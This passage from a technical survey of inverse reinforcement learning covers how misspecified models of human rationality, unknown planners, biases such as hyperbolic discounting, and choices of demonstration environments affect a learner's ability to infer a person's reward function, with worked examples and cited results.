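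Entropy-regularised agents don't always meet this condition. The walker in the earlier example took the more rewarding path through the wood only 44% of the time, so a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the road was better. For a learner that assumes entropy regularisation instead, Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors that leave the best policy intact.

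The optimality model tolerates no error. By the lemma, any harmless $g$ must have the form $f(t(R))$, where $t$ preserves the optimal policies. But an optimal agent's behaviour depends only on which policies are optimal, so $f(t(R))=f(R)$, and $g$ is the same model as $f$. For example, if a commuter who likes driving best takes the bus once by mistake, a learner that assumes optimality has to conclude that the bus is as good as the car.

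### Small errors in patience or dynamics

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even if the learner only needs the best policy. This is a problem because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

Skalse and Abate expected in 2023 that a small error of this kind would presumably do only a little damage. They returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using the same distance between rewards as before, where 1 means opposite rankings of policies. They proved that, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible. (For the discount factor, this assumes that actions affect where the agent goes.)

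The number 0.5 comes from pairs of rewards that the learner can't tell apart under one discount factor but that rank policies in nearly opposite orders under another. The learner gives the same answer for both rewards, so its answer must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

The loan from the earlier section shows how such an error arises. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent to the loan and takes it half the time, but a learner that assumes 0.89 expects the agent to take it almost every time. If the learner knows the sums involved, it can explain the refusals only by inferring a 10-point dislike of borrowing, which the agent doesn't have.

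*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also covers small errors in the policy itself, which are unavoidable when a learner estimates it from finite data. Given such errors, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including both softmax models, can guarantee a roughly correct ranking. An agent that slightly prefers driving to cycling behaves almost like one that slightly prefers cycling, so a tiny error in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred preference.

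That last result is less serious than it sounds, because an almost indifferent agent loses almost nothing if we get its preference backwards. The results about discounting and dynamics are more worrying because they can involve preferences that matter a great deal to the agent, though they are still worst cases. In experiments with models of human behaviour from psychology, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan's group also found that the errors shrank as the models improved.

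### Exchanging a false assumption for ambiguity

To avoid assuming the wrong decision rule for the agent, a learner could treat the rule as unknown and infer it together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analysed this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the decision rule a *planner*, $p$, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The learner sees the whole policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs $(p,R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

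Every reward now fits. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. A commuter who drives every day might be any of these:

- someone who wants nothing and drives regardless;
- someone who gets 1 point for driving and picks the action with the highest immediate reward;
- someone who *loses* 1 point for driving and picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

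The last two are one case of a general equivalence between a rational agent with reward $R$ and an anti-rational agent with reward $-R$. The anti-rational agent always does the worst thing by its own standards, so the two behave identically in every environment, and observing the agent elsewhere doesn't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in this respect the ambiguity is worse than Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability.

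Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out the anti-rational explanation by preferring simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few more instructions turn any explanation into the policy (apply the planner to the reward), so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. A few instructions also turn the policy into any of the three explanations above, so those three are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of a person, which separates preferences from biases, contains more information and so needs a longer program. Negating both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to that length, so the anti-rational version of the sensible account is nearly as simple as the original.

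The argument isn't a complete proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann call the results semi-formal and restrict them to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined satisfactorily.

They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that it can't get from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Without any such assumptions, whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

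A fairly weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, is enough to rule out the anti-rational commuter. It doesn't settle whether Bob values smoking or is addicted, because both explanations are plausible pairs of planner and reward that fit his behaviour. A learner that considers both faces an ambiguity, while one that considers only that Bob values smoking may have a wrong model.

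Adding a single bias to the model is a compromise, but it has to be the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

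Reducing ambiguity can also introduce misspecification. A learner that fixes the reward of a reference action gets a single reward function instead of a wide set, but if the fixed value is wrong, its model is misspecified.

### When the model of discounting is right

One might hope that an accurate model of a bias would at least leave no more ambiguity than the standard models do. For hyperbolic discounting, it leaves a different kind, which matters more. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, begin with an example about a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. Going home is worth nothing. With $k=1$, the whole plan is worth

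$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

at the start, so buying and exercising looks worthwhile. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, and it would rather go home.

The agent's behaviour depends on how it handles this change of mind. A *resolute* agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and never buys the membership. Under exponential discounting, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is constant, preferences don't change in this way and all three agents behave identically.

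Skalse and Abate then construct a softmax version of each agent and ask what a learner can infer if it knows the agent's type, noise and discounting exactly. They study environments in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. In nearly all of these, for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when $\gamma$ equals the weight the agent gives to a reward one step away.

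The reason is similar to the one behind the deposit. With $k=1$, the agent gives half weight to a reward one step away, so it is indifferent to losing 1 point now and gaining 2 at the next step. A learner therefore can't tell whether the true reward includes such a trade. But a planner with $\gamma=0.9$ would gain 0.8 points from the trade, so whether the reward includes it affects what that planner should do.

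Setting $\gamma=1/2$ makes the planner indifferent to this trade too, but doesn't match the agent's discounting at longer delays. The agent gives a reward two steps away a third of the weight of an immediate one, while the planner gives it a quarter. No single $\gamma$ matches hyperbolic discounting at every delay.

Anyone who wants to help Alice would presumably want to plan consistently, without putting off the paper every day as she does. But even with a perfect model of her procrastination and unlimited data, they may not be able to determine the best consistent plan.

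Other biases can make the reward easier to identify. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan and colleagues, includes an example with a hole and two rewards of unknown size. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so its behaviour gives no evidence about them. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The learner has to model the person as optimistic, or it might infer that falling into the hole isn't very bad.

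### Checking whether any reward fits

If no reward fits the data, the learner's model must be wrong. In a single environment, this test can't detect a wrong softmax model, because any policy that gives every action positive probability fits some reward, by the free-function formula. To make the test useful, the learner has to restrict the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state, or observe the agent in a second environment.

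With two environments, the learner has more equations than unknowns. Suppose there are $n$ states and $k$ actions, and the pair of environments determines the reward up to a constant. The two policies supply $2n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and the reward accounts for $nk-1$ of them. That leaves $n(k-2)+1$ conditions that the behaviour must satisfy if the model of the agent is right, or 31 conditions with ten states and five actions.

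The two-state example has only one such condition. Let $\delta(a\mid s)$ be the change in $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ when A becomes inescapable. Requiring the reward to be the same in both environments gives four equations, and eliminating the two unknown value functions leaves

$$(1-\gamma)\,\delta(\text{switch}\mid B)=\delta(\text{stay}\mid B)-\gamma\,\delta(\text{stay}\mid A).$$

Suppose the agent chooses each action half the time in the original environment, and chooses "stay" at A 80% of the time once A is inescapable. With $\gamma=0.9$, it should then choose "stay" at B about 72% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no reward function fits all the observations, so at least one of the learner's assumptions is wrong.

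The learner knows that one of its assumptions is wrong, but not which one. A learner that assumed $\gamma\approx0.585$ would find a reward that fits these figures perfectly. The agent might also have wanted different things in the two environments, or it might not follow the softmax rule at all. If the learner uses the extra equation to estimate $\gamma$, it has no equation left to test the model with. Larger problems have more spare equations, and Rawat and Rust mention several results in which behaviour determines the discount factor as well as the reward, given further assumptions.

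The test misses any error that makes the agent look like a correctly modelled agent with a different reward. A wrong noise level is one example, since $\lambda$ cancels out of the condition, but that error doesn't affect the ranking of policies. A more serious error occurs when the agent has the deposit reward and doesn't realise that A has become inescapable. It still chooses each action half the time, so all the changes $\delta$ are zero and the condition holds exactly. The learner concludes that the agent has the flat reward and is wrong by as much as 10 points, even though the behaviour has passed the test and only one reward fits, up to a constant. An anti-rational agent would also pass the test in any number of environments.

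With real data, no model fits exactly, so the learner has to decide whether a discrepancy is too large to be chance. A flexible model makes this harder. The learner that watched Alice could explain six days of waiting and a sudden burst of work by assuming more noise, so it always had an explanation that fitted.

Accurate predictions aren't much reassurance either. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that infers the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong could easily predict fewer days correctly, although its predictions would be much better if a shortcut to the goal appeared.

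### Learning the decision rule

A learner could also find out how an agent makes decisions by watching it in tasks where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study that uses this idea to infer the beliefs of professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues could fix the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they then inferred how players thought serve direction affected their chances of winning.

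Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole decision rule. They simulated agents on a grid with good and bad squares, where moves did not always take the agent where it intended. Some agents discounted hyperbolically, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some could plan only a few steps ahead. The learner represented the unknown planner as a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. It trained the network on tasks with known rewards until it reproduced the agent's choices. Then it held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in the other tasks until the network's output matched what the agent did there.

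This requires the agent to plan the same way in every task. Without known rewards, that assumption isn't enough, because an agent that minimises $-R$ in every task is just as consistent as one that maximises $R$. A task with a known reward removes this ambiguity, since an anti-rational tennis player, for example, would try to lose. Shah and colleagues also tested a version without known rewards, in which the learner assumed the agent was close to optimal.

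Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from modelling the bias, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. In 2019, Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine data with what psychologists know about human biases. They also noted that better networks would reduce the loss from inaccurate planning.

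Even with better networks, the learner couldn't determine whether people plan the same way in different tasks. Shah and colleagues think they often don't, because people have rules of thumb for particular kinds of problem. Someone who plays chess patiently may still put off writing a paper. If the learner applies the chess player's decision rule to writing the paper, it has a wrong model again, and it can't detect the error from the known tasks.

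The method also depends on the known rewards being right. This is a safe assumption in a tennis match, but to learn how addiction affects Bob's choices, a learner would need examples of Bob smoking and a statement of how much he really wants to smoke.

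## Choosing environments freely to pin down the reward

In the corridor z–y–x, an optimal agent's behaviour was consistent with any $R(y)$ from $-90$ to 10. Suppose the true value is 3, with $R(z)=0$ and $R(x)=10$ as before. If the learner closes off x, the agent can settle only at y or z. It settles at y, which rules out every negative value of $R(y)$.

The true reward is in every environment's feasible reward set, so the learner can discard any reward outside the overlap of these sets. Amin and Singh asked how small the overlap can get if the learner can design the environments, giving every action any transition probabilities. In their setting, the agent is optimal, its reward depends only on the state, and the learner sees its full policy in each environment. They proved that a few well-designed environments determine the reward as accurately as the learner wants, up to its unit and zero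 point, unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

### A tournament between states

The algorithm first looks for the agent's best and worst states. It pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions, one that stays put and one that moves to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays at $s$ when it could move to $s'$, then $R(s)\ge R(s')$, whatever its discount factor. The pairs don't affect each other, so one environment can test them all at once.

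The winning states then form new pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and after about $\log_2 d$ environments only the most rewarding of the $d$ states is left. A second tournament, which keeps the less rewarding state of each pair, finds the least rewarding state overall. With 100 states, each tournament takes seven rounds.

### Lotteries between the best and the worst

The learner now makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state $s$, the agent can either stay or take a lottery, which sends it to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst state otherwise. Rescale the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 per step and the best is worth 1. Staying for ever is then worth $R(s)/(1-\gamma)$, and taking the lottery is worth $R(s)+\gamma p/(1-\gamma)$, so

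$$\text{lottery}-\text{staying}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl(p-R(s)\bigr).$$

The agent takes the lottery if $p$ is above $R(s)$ and stays if $p$ is below it, so the probability at which the agent is indifferent is the rescaled reward. The learner doesn't need to know the discount factor, which affects the size of the difference in value between the two options but not its sign.

Binary search finds this probability. The learner starts with $p=1/2$, and each choice the agent makes halves the range in which $R(s)$ can lie. Every state can have its own lottery, so one environment moves all the searches forward. After $k$ environments each range has width $2^{-k}$, and its midpoint is off by at most half of that. To get every reward to within $\varepsilon$, the learner needs roughly

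$$2\log_2 d+\log_2(1/\varepsilon)=O\bigl(\log(d/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

environments. For 100 states and an error of at most 0.01, that is $7+7+6=20$. Doubling the number of states adds only two more.

The count is this low because a full policy contains an answer for every state. In the example, the six environments with lotteries provide 98 answers each, or 588 in total.

Economists have long measured preferences in a similar way. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined the utility of an outcome by the lottery between a better and a worse outcome that a person finds just as good as the outcome itself. Amin and Singh point out that preference elicitation usually lets the learner ask direct questions, such as whether a reward is above a given number, while their learner only watches what the agent does.

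### Seven lotteries in the corridor

The test against z left $R(y)$ between 0 and 10, so x is the best state and z the worst. The learner now offers the agent at y a series of lotteries between them:

| Chance of x | Equivalent reward per step | Agent's choice | Range left for $R(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | lottery | 0 to 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | stay | 2.5 to 5 |
| 0.375 | 3.75 | lottery | 2.5 to 3.75 |
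| 0.3125 | 3.125 | lottery | 2.5 to 3.125 |
| 0.2813 | 2.813 | stay | 2.813 to 3.125 |
| 0.2969 | 2.969 | stay | 2.969 to 3.125 |
| 0.3047 | 3.047 | lottery | 2.969 to 3.047 |

The range is now about 0.08 wide, and the lotteries are closing in on the indifference point, $p=0.3$.

Some uses of the reward need less precision. In the walled corridor, an agent at y should stay there as long as $R(y)$ is positive, so the test against z was already enough to decide whether it should stay. The lotteries matter if leaving y is a gamble, for example if the agent has a 40% chance of reaching x and will otherwise be stuck at z.

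Cao and colleagues needed only two sufficiently different environments to identify a softmax agent's reward function. An optimal agent's choices, however, don't show how strong its preferences are, so the learner has to narrow down the reward function one comparison at a time.

### Tasks with a known reward

Amin and colleagues apply the same idea to a person who does many tasks in a day, such as getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with co-workers. Each task has its own goal, but the person also cares throughout about things like health, money and staying within the law. In task $t$, the person acts optimally for the reward $\theta_*+R_t$. The learner knows $R_t$, the reward specific to that task, and has to infer $\theta_*$, the reward shared by all tasks. Amin and colleagues call this problem *repeated IRL*. They assume that $\theta_*$ lies between $-1$ and 1 in every state and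 set it to 0 in one reference state.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure the unknown reward $\theta_*$ by varying a known reward $R_t$ that is added to it. In each state $s$ other than the reference state, the agent can either stay or move to the reference state, which is inescapable and worth 0. The agent stays at $s$ if $\theta_*(s)+R_t(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. In the corridor, with z as the reference state, the agent would stay at y if the known reward there were −2.5 per step but leave if it were −5, so the unknown reward $R(y)$ must be between 2.5 and 5.

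The learner again runs a binary search in every state at once. It doesn't need a tournament, because the known reward sets the scale, as the best and worst states did before. The number of tasks is therefore $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$, regardless of the number of states. Seven tasks are enough for an error below 0.01.

### When someone else chooses the tasks

A household robot or a car usually can't choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also consider an adversary that makes each task as awkward as possible. The learner proposes a policy, and the person compares it with the best one. If the proposed policy loses at least $\varepsilon$ per step by comparison, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise, nothing happens.

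In this setting the learner may never identify $\theta_*$. If the adversary set the same task every time, the learner would get no new information after the first demonstration, but it could copy that demonstration and never surprise the person again. Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of surprises.

Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidates for $\theta_*$ and plans as if its centre $c$ were the truth. Let $\eta$ be the share of (discounted) time that the learner's policy spends in each state, and $\eta_*$ the same for the person's policy. The return per step is the reward vector multiplied by this vector. A surprise means that

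$$(\theta_*+R_t)\cdot(\eta_*-\eta)>\varepsilon,$$

while the learner's own plan was optimal for $c+R_t$, so

$$(c+R_t)\cdot(\eta_*-\eta)\le 0.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $(\theta_*-c)\cdot(\eta_*-\eta)>\varepsilon$. The known reward cancels, and $\theta_*$ must lie on one side of a plane through the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

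With $d$ unknown numbers (one fewer than the number of states), each surprise shrinks the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume also has a lower limit, because a cut never removes a candidate that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\theta_*$ in every state. Comparing the initial volume with this limit shows that the number of surprises is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}=O\bigl(d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

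For ten unknown numbers and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this comes to about 1,570 surprises, even over a billion tasks.

Some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable. An adversary can ask about one state at a time and set the known reward so that the learner cannot tell whether the total is positive or negative. The learner then guesses wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for that one state. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can surprise any learner on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times. With the numbers above, their proof guarantees about a dozen surprises.

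The person has to judge every plan, including the good ones. Amin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the learner needs only a yes or a no, and because a loss the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. The second reason seems fairer for parking than for medicine, where the harm may show up much later. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) adapts the ellipsoid method to problems such as choosing treatments when the right goal depends on the patient's age and weight. This version also needs an expert to evaluate the learner's policy.

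### Better cuts and total losses

Much of the gap between a dozen and 1,570 comes from the ellipsoids. With ten unknown numbers, a cut is only guaranteed to remove 4.4% of the volume, because the new ellipsoid also covers regions the learner had already ruled out. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) study a closely related problem, in which a navigation service recommends a route and then sees which route the user prefers. Rather than use ellipsoids, they cut through the centre of gravity of the candidate set itself, which always removes at least 37% of the volume. Combined with the argument of Amin and colleagues, this would reduce the limit from 1,570 surprises to about 130, and the limit would scale with $d$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the lower bound.

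Counting surprises ignores losses smaller than $\varepsilon$, which could add up over many tasks. Gollapudi and colleagues bound the total loss over $T$ rounds by $O(d\log T)$. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removes the dependence on $T$. Its method makes each decision by a weighted vote over a large collection of candidate rewards, at many levels of accuracy at once. A candidate gains weight if the person's choice is acceptable under it but the learner's is not. The total loss is then $O(d)$, although counting the votes can take a very long time.

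Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, lowers this to $O(\sqrt d)$ on average and shows that no learner can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor. The theorem's constant is $2^{21}$, about two million, so the bound describes how the loss grows but is little guide to its size in a real problem. In all three papers the learner sees the best choice after every round, so it gets more demonstrations than in repeated IRL.

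### One environment with many rewards

In an intermediate case, the learner has one fixed environment but can set the known reward. A good choice is then $R_t=-c$, which cancels the learner's current best guess, $c$. If the guess is right, the person is indifferent between all policies, so any preference they still show is evidence of an error in the guess.

This works only if the policies available in the environment differ enough. Amin and colleagues measure this difference with a number called the *spread*, which is zero if some combination of states gets the same share of time under every policy. The spread is zero for the commuter who enjoys sunny days, and no known reward would reveal that preference. If the spread is positive, $O(d^2\log(d/\varepsilon))$ tasks can be enough, and the remaining error is proportional to $\varepsilon$ divided by the spread. The proof assumes that when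 the learner rates several policies as equally good, it happens to pick one that surprises the person.

### If the learner sees only trajectories

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) note that repeated IRL gives the learner full information about the expert's policy. But in practice a learner is more likely to see one trajectory at a time.

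Amin and Singh's tests still work when the learner sees trajectories instead of full policies, as long as it can choose where each trajectory starts, but they take much longer. A trajectory that starts at $s$ shows the choice at $s$ and nothing about the other lotteries. For 100 states, tests that needed 20 full policies would need nearly 800 trajectories. The number of trajectories grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas the number of full policies grew with the logarithm. The same applies to repeated IRL when the learner chooses the tasks.

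When an adversary chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues have to change how the person gives feedback. A single trajectory can turn out badly through bad luck, so the person now judges each action and objects if it is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. The person then demonstrates what to do from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the start of the task might never reach that state.

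One demonstration is also too noisy to justify a cut, so the learner collects a batch and makes one cut using their average. With high probability, the number of mistakes is still bounded, by about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ ignoring logarithms. Making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies this bound by about a hundred, while with full information it would add only about 500 surprises to the 1,570.

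### Mistakes, gambles and mazes

Binary search can't recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the agent in the corridor mistakenly stays at y when the learner offers the first lottery. The learner concludes that $R(y)$ is at least 5. The agent then correctly takes the next six lotteries, and the learner ends up with a range from 5 to 5.08. The true value is 3, but no later answer contradicts the result. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ would make this mistake about 14% of the time. The learner could repeat each test and go with the majority. This takes more observations, though, and as $p$ approaches 0.3 the agent becomes almost equally likely to choose either option.

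The ellipsoid method has the same weakness, because one bad demonstration can make the learner discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains $\theta_*$. Some methods for the related recommendation problem tolerate errors better. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) bounds the learner's loss when the person's choices fall short of the best ones by a total of $\Delta$. The loss relative to those choices is at most of order $d\log T+\sqrt{\Delta d\log T}$, so occasional errors have a limited effect.

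The learner makes systematic errors when the lottery test's assumptions are wrong. The test assumes that the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities and that its reward depends only on the state. If the agent in the corridor dislikes gambling itself, and taking any lottery carries a one-time penalty of 9 points, its indifference point moves from 0.3 to 0.4 and the learner infers that $R(y)$ is 4. If the agent is anti-rational, the learner swaps the best and worst states, and designing more environments wouldn't reveal the mistake.

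Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic for a learner to control the dynamics completely. Nobody can offer a person a lottery between living forever in the best situation they know and living forever in the worst, and a psychologist can't make a mouse jump from one corner of a maze to another. The agent also has to understand each new environment before its choices there can reveal its reward.

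Smaller changes are easier to make. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention moving objects and adding obstacles, and Amin and Singh show how walls can replace lotteries. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to square y, four steps away, rather than square x, eleven steps away. If the other squares are worth nothing, this choice shows that $R(y)\ge\gamma^7R(x)$. The seven extra steps scale down the reward at x as a lottery's probability would, but the learner now needs to know the agent's discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma=0.9$, y is worth at least 48% as much as x, but if $\gamma=0.8$, the lower bound is only 21%.

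## Choosing among a limited set of environments

A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze, and a robotics lab can change the weight or friction of the objects people handle in demonstrations. Neither can set transition probabilities at will, as the lottery method requires. A learner in this position can choose only from a limited set of environments, and often lacks the resources to try them all. Even trying every one may leave the reward ambiguous, because it only shows how the agent behaves in those environments.

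Take the corridor z–y–x again, with $R(z)=0$, $R(x)=10$ and $R(y)$ somewhere between $-90$ and 10. Suppose the learner can make either of two changes:

- *A wall between y and x.* An agent at y then settles there if $R(y)$ is positive and goes back to z if it is negative.
- *A sticky floor at y.* Half of the agent's attempts to step from y to x fail and leave it at y. If it keeps trying, $V(y)=R(y)+0.9\,(50+\tfrac12V(y))$, so $V(y)=(R(y)+45)/0.55$. An agent at z therefore sets out for x if $R(y)$ is above $-45$ and stays at z if it is below.

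If the true value is 3 and the learner tries both the wall and the sticky floor, it gets a range from 0 to 10, and using either again will not narrow that range. If the learner is limited to one demonstration, it needs a rule for choosing between them.

### Removing as many candidates as possible

The rule that Amin and Singh propose is to pick the environment that is sure to remove the most volume from the feasible reward set. Let $K$ be the current feasible set and $K(E,\pi)$ the set of rewards for which policy $\pi$ is optimal in environment $E$. The learner chooses

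$$E_{\text{next}}\in\arg\max_{E}\;\min_{R\in K}\;\min_{\pi\text{ optimal for }R\text{ in }E}\;\Big[\mathrm{Vol}(K)-\mathrm{Vol}\big(K\cap K(E,\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The two minima make this a worst-case score, since the learner doesn't know which policy it will see. If the learner has a prior, "volume" can also mean probability under that prior.

In the corridor, volume is the length of the range for $R(y)$. The wall removes 90 points of the range if the agent settles at y, but only 10 if it leaves. The sticky floor removes 45 if the agent sets out from z and 55 if it doesn't. The wall is therefore guaranteed to remove at least 10 points and the sticky floor at least 45, so the learner tries the sticky floor first. The agent sets out, which leaves a range from $-45$ to 10. The learner then tries the wall, which removes another 45 points.

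If the wall had come first, it would have removed 90. An experiment can only remove rewards that earlier experiments left in place, so running it after others never increases the number it removes. Functions with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*. For these functions, a greedy rule, which looks only one step ahead, is often nearly as good as careful planning.

To make this precise, let $\mathrm{OPT}_n$ be the volume that the best possible strategy is sure to remove with $n$ experiments. Amin and Singh prove that some available environment always closes at least $1/n$ of the gap between the volume removed so far and $\mathrm{OPT}_n$. After $B$ greedy experiments, the remaining gap is therefore at most

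$$\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^{B}\mathrm{OPT}_n\;\le\;e^{-B/n}\,V,$$

where $V$ is the initial volume. The gap is below $\varepsilon$ once $B=n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$. If the best strategy needs five experiments, 24 greedy ones are enough to come within 1% of the initial volume of what it achieves.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds when there are many states. With 100 unknown rewards, shortening every range by 5% already removes more than 99% of the volume. Shrinking every range to a hundredth of its length means reducing the volume by a factor of $100^{100}$, and for that level of precision the theorem guarantees only that the greedy rule needs at most about 460 times as many experiments as the best strategy. A small volume also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of every reward, because a long, thin set can have a small volume.

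Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on the same simulated mazes as the margin rule. After a single maze, the margin rule was off by more than 5 at the worst-judged square. For the greedy rule, they showed the learner the agent's full policy in 25 mazes, one after another, and averaged the results over 20 simulations. The greedy rule reduced the error to 0.27. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random ended at 0.97, a level the greedy rule had reached after 16 mazes.

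A learner that finds the one square worth 10 but misses one of the five worth 1 has an error of 1. The average error of 0.97 with random mazes therefore suggests that the learner often missed some of the small rewards. This error also seemed to have stopped falling, while the greedy rule's error was still going down.

The exact greedy choice is not computable in general, so the learner approximated it. In each round it drew ten random mazes, sampled 1,000 rewards from the feasible set, and estimated how much of the set's volume each maze would remove. Its advantage over random choice came from taking the best of the ten mazes, which required computing how agents with up to 1,000 different rewards would behave in each.

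### Choosing where the learner would lose most

Measuring uncertainty by volume gives all of it equal weight, although some of it may never matter. Suppose every task in the corridor starts at y. With the sticky floor, an agent at y should keep trying to reach x for any $R(y)$ between $-90$ and 10. Knowing whether an agent at z sets out would not help the learner in these tasks, but under the greedy rule it still tries the sticky floor first.

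Kleine Buening and colleagues instead pick the environment in which the learner's best plan is expected to lose the most. Write $V_P^\pi(R)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$ and reward $R$, and $V_P^*(R)$ for the best possible return. The learner has a probability distribution over rewards, its current belief, and chooses

$$P_{\text{next}}\in\arg\max_{P}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V_P^*(R)-V_P^\pi(R)\right].$$

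The expected loss is called *Bayesian regret*. As with the centroid, the policy that minimises it is the optimal policy for the average reward.

If the learner considers every $R(y)$ from $-90$ to 10 equally likely, the average is $-40$. With the sticky floor, planning with $-40$ loses nothing, since the agent at y should try for x whatever $R(y)$ is. With the wall, planning with $-40$ means leaving y, which loses $9R(y)$ points if $R(y)$ is positive. The expected loss is 4.5 points, so the learner chooses the wall under this rule. Once the agent settles at y, the learner knows that $R(y)$ is between 0 and 10 and can plan without regret in either environment.

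The learner can then stop, even though it still doesn't know $R(y)$. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest regret across the listed environments is zero, the average reward gives an optimal policy in each of them. They give no bound on how many demonstrations it takes to reach zero regret.

The first test of the rule used a small maze with three goals, worth 1 each, and strips of lava, worth $-1$. The learner could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two trajectories in each maze it chose. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched the agent in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal. Random obstacles also failed to reveal all the goals, and on a second layout they still hadn't after eight mazes. These are illustrative runs, so they don't show how often each method succeeds.

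A second set of experiments used tasks with continuous movement: a maze and three simulated robots called Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and ten others for testing. The maze environments differed in their walls, and the robot environments differed in gravity and the robot's body. Every learner got 50 demonstrations. The table gives the average return in the test environments, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

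| Task | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Seeing several environments helped on all three robots, but choosing them carefully helped only on Swimmer. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice did at least as well, and the differences are within the margin of error. In the maze, by contrast, random variety added almost nothing and the whole improvement came from selection. (Swimmer hardly needed a reward at all: a policy that simply copied the expert's actions scored 130.)

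Regret is slow to compute because the learner has to find a good policy for every candidate reward in every environment it considers. The number of these optimisations grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds on the simulated robots took between half a day and a full day on one machine. In these larger tasks, the learner's belief was also very crude, with just one reward estimate for each environment it had seen so far.

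### How strongly behaviour responds to the reward

Regret measures how much the learner could lose in an environment, but not how much it would learn from a demonstration there. The rule of Villin and colleagues starts with how much the learner would learn, then relates that to how much it could lose.

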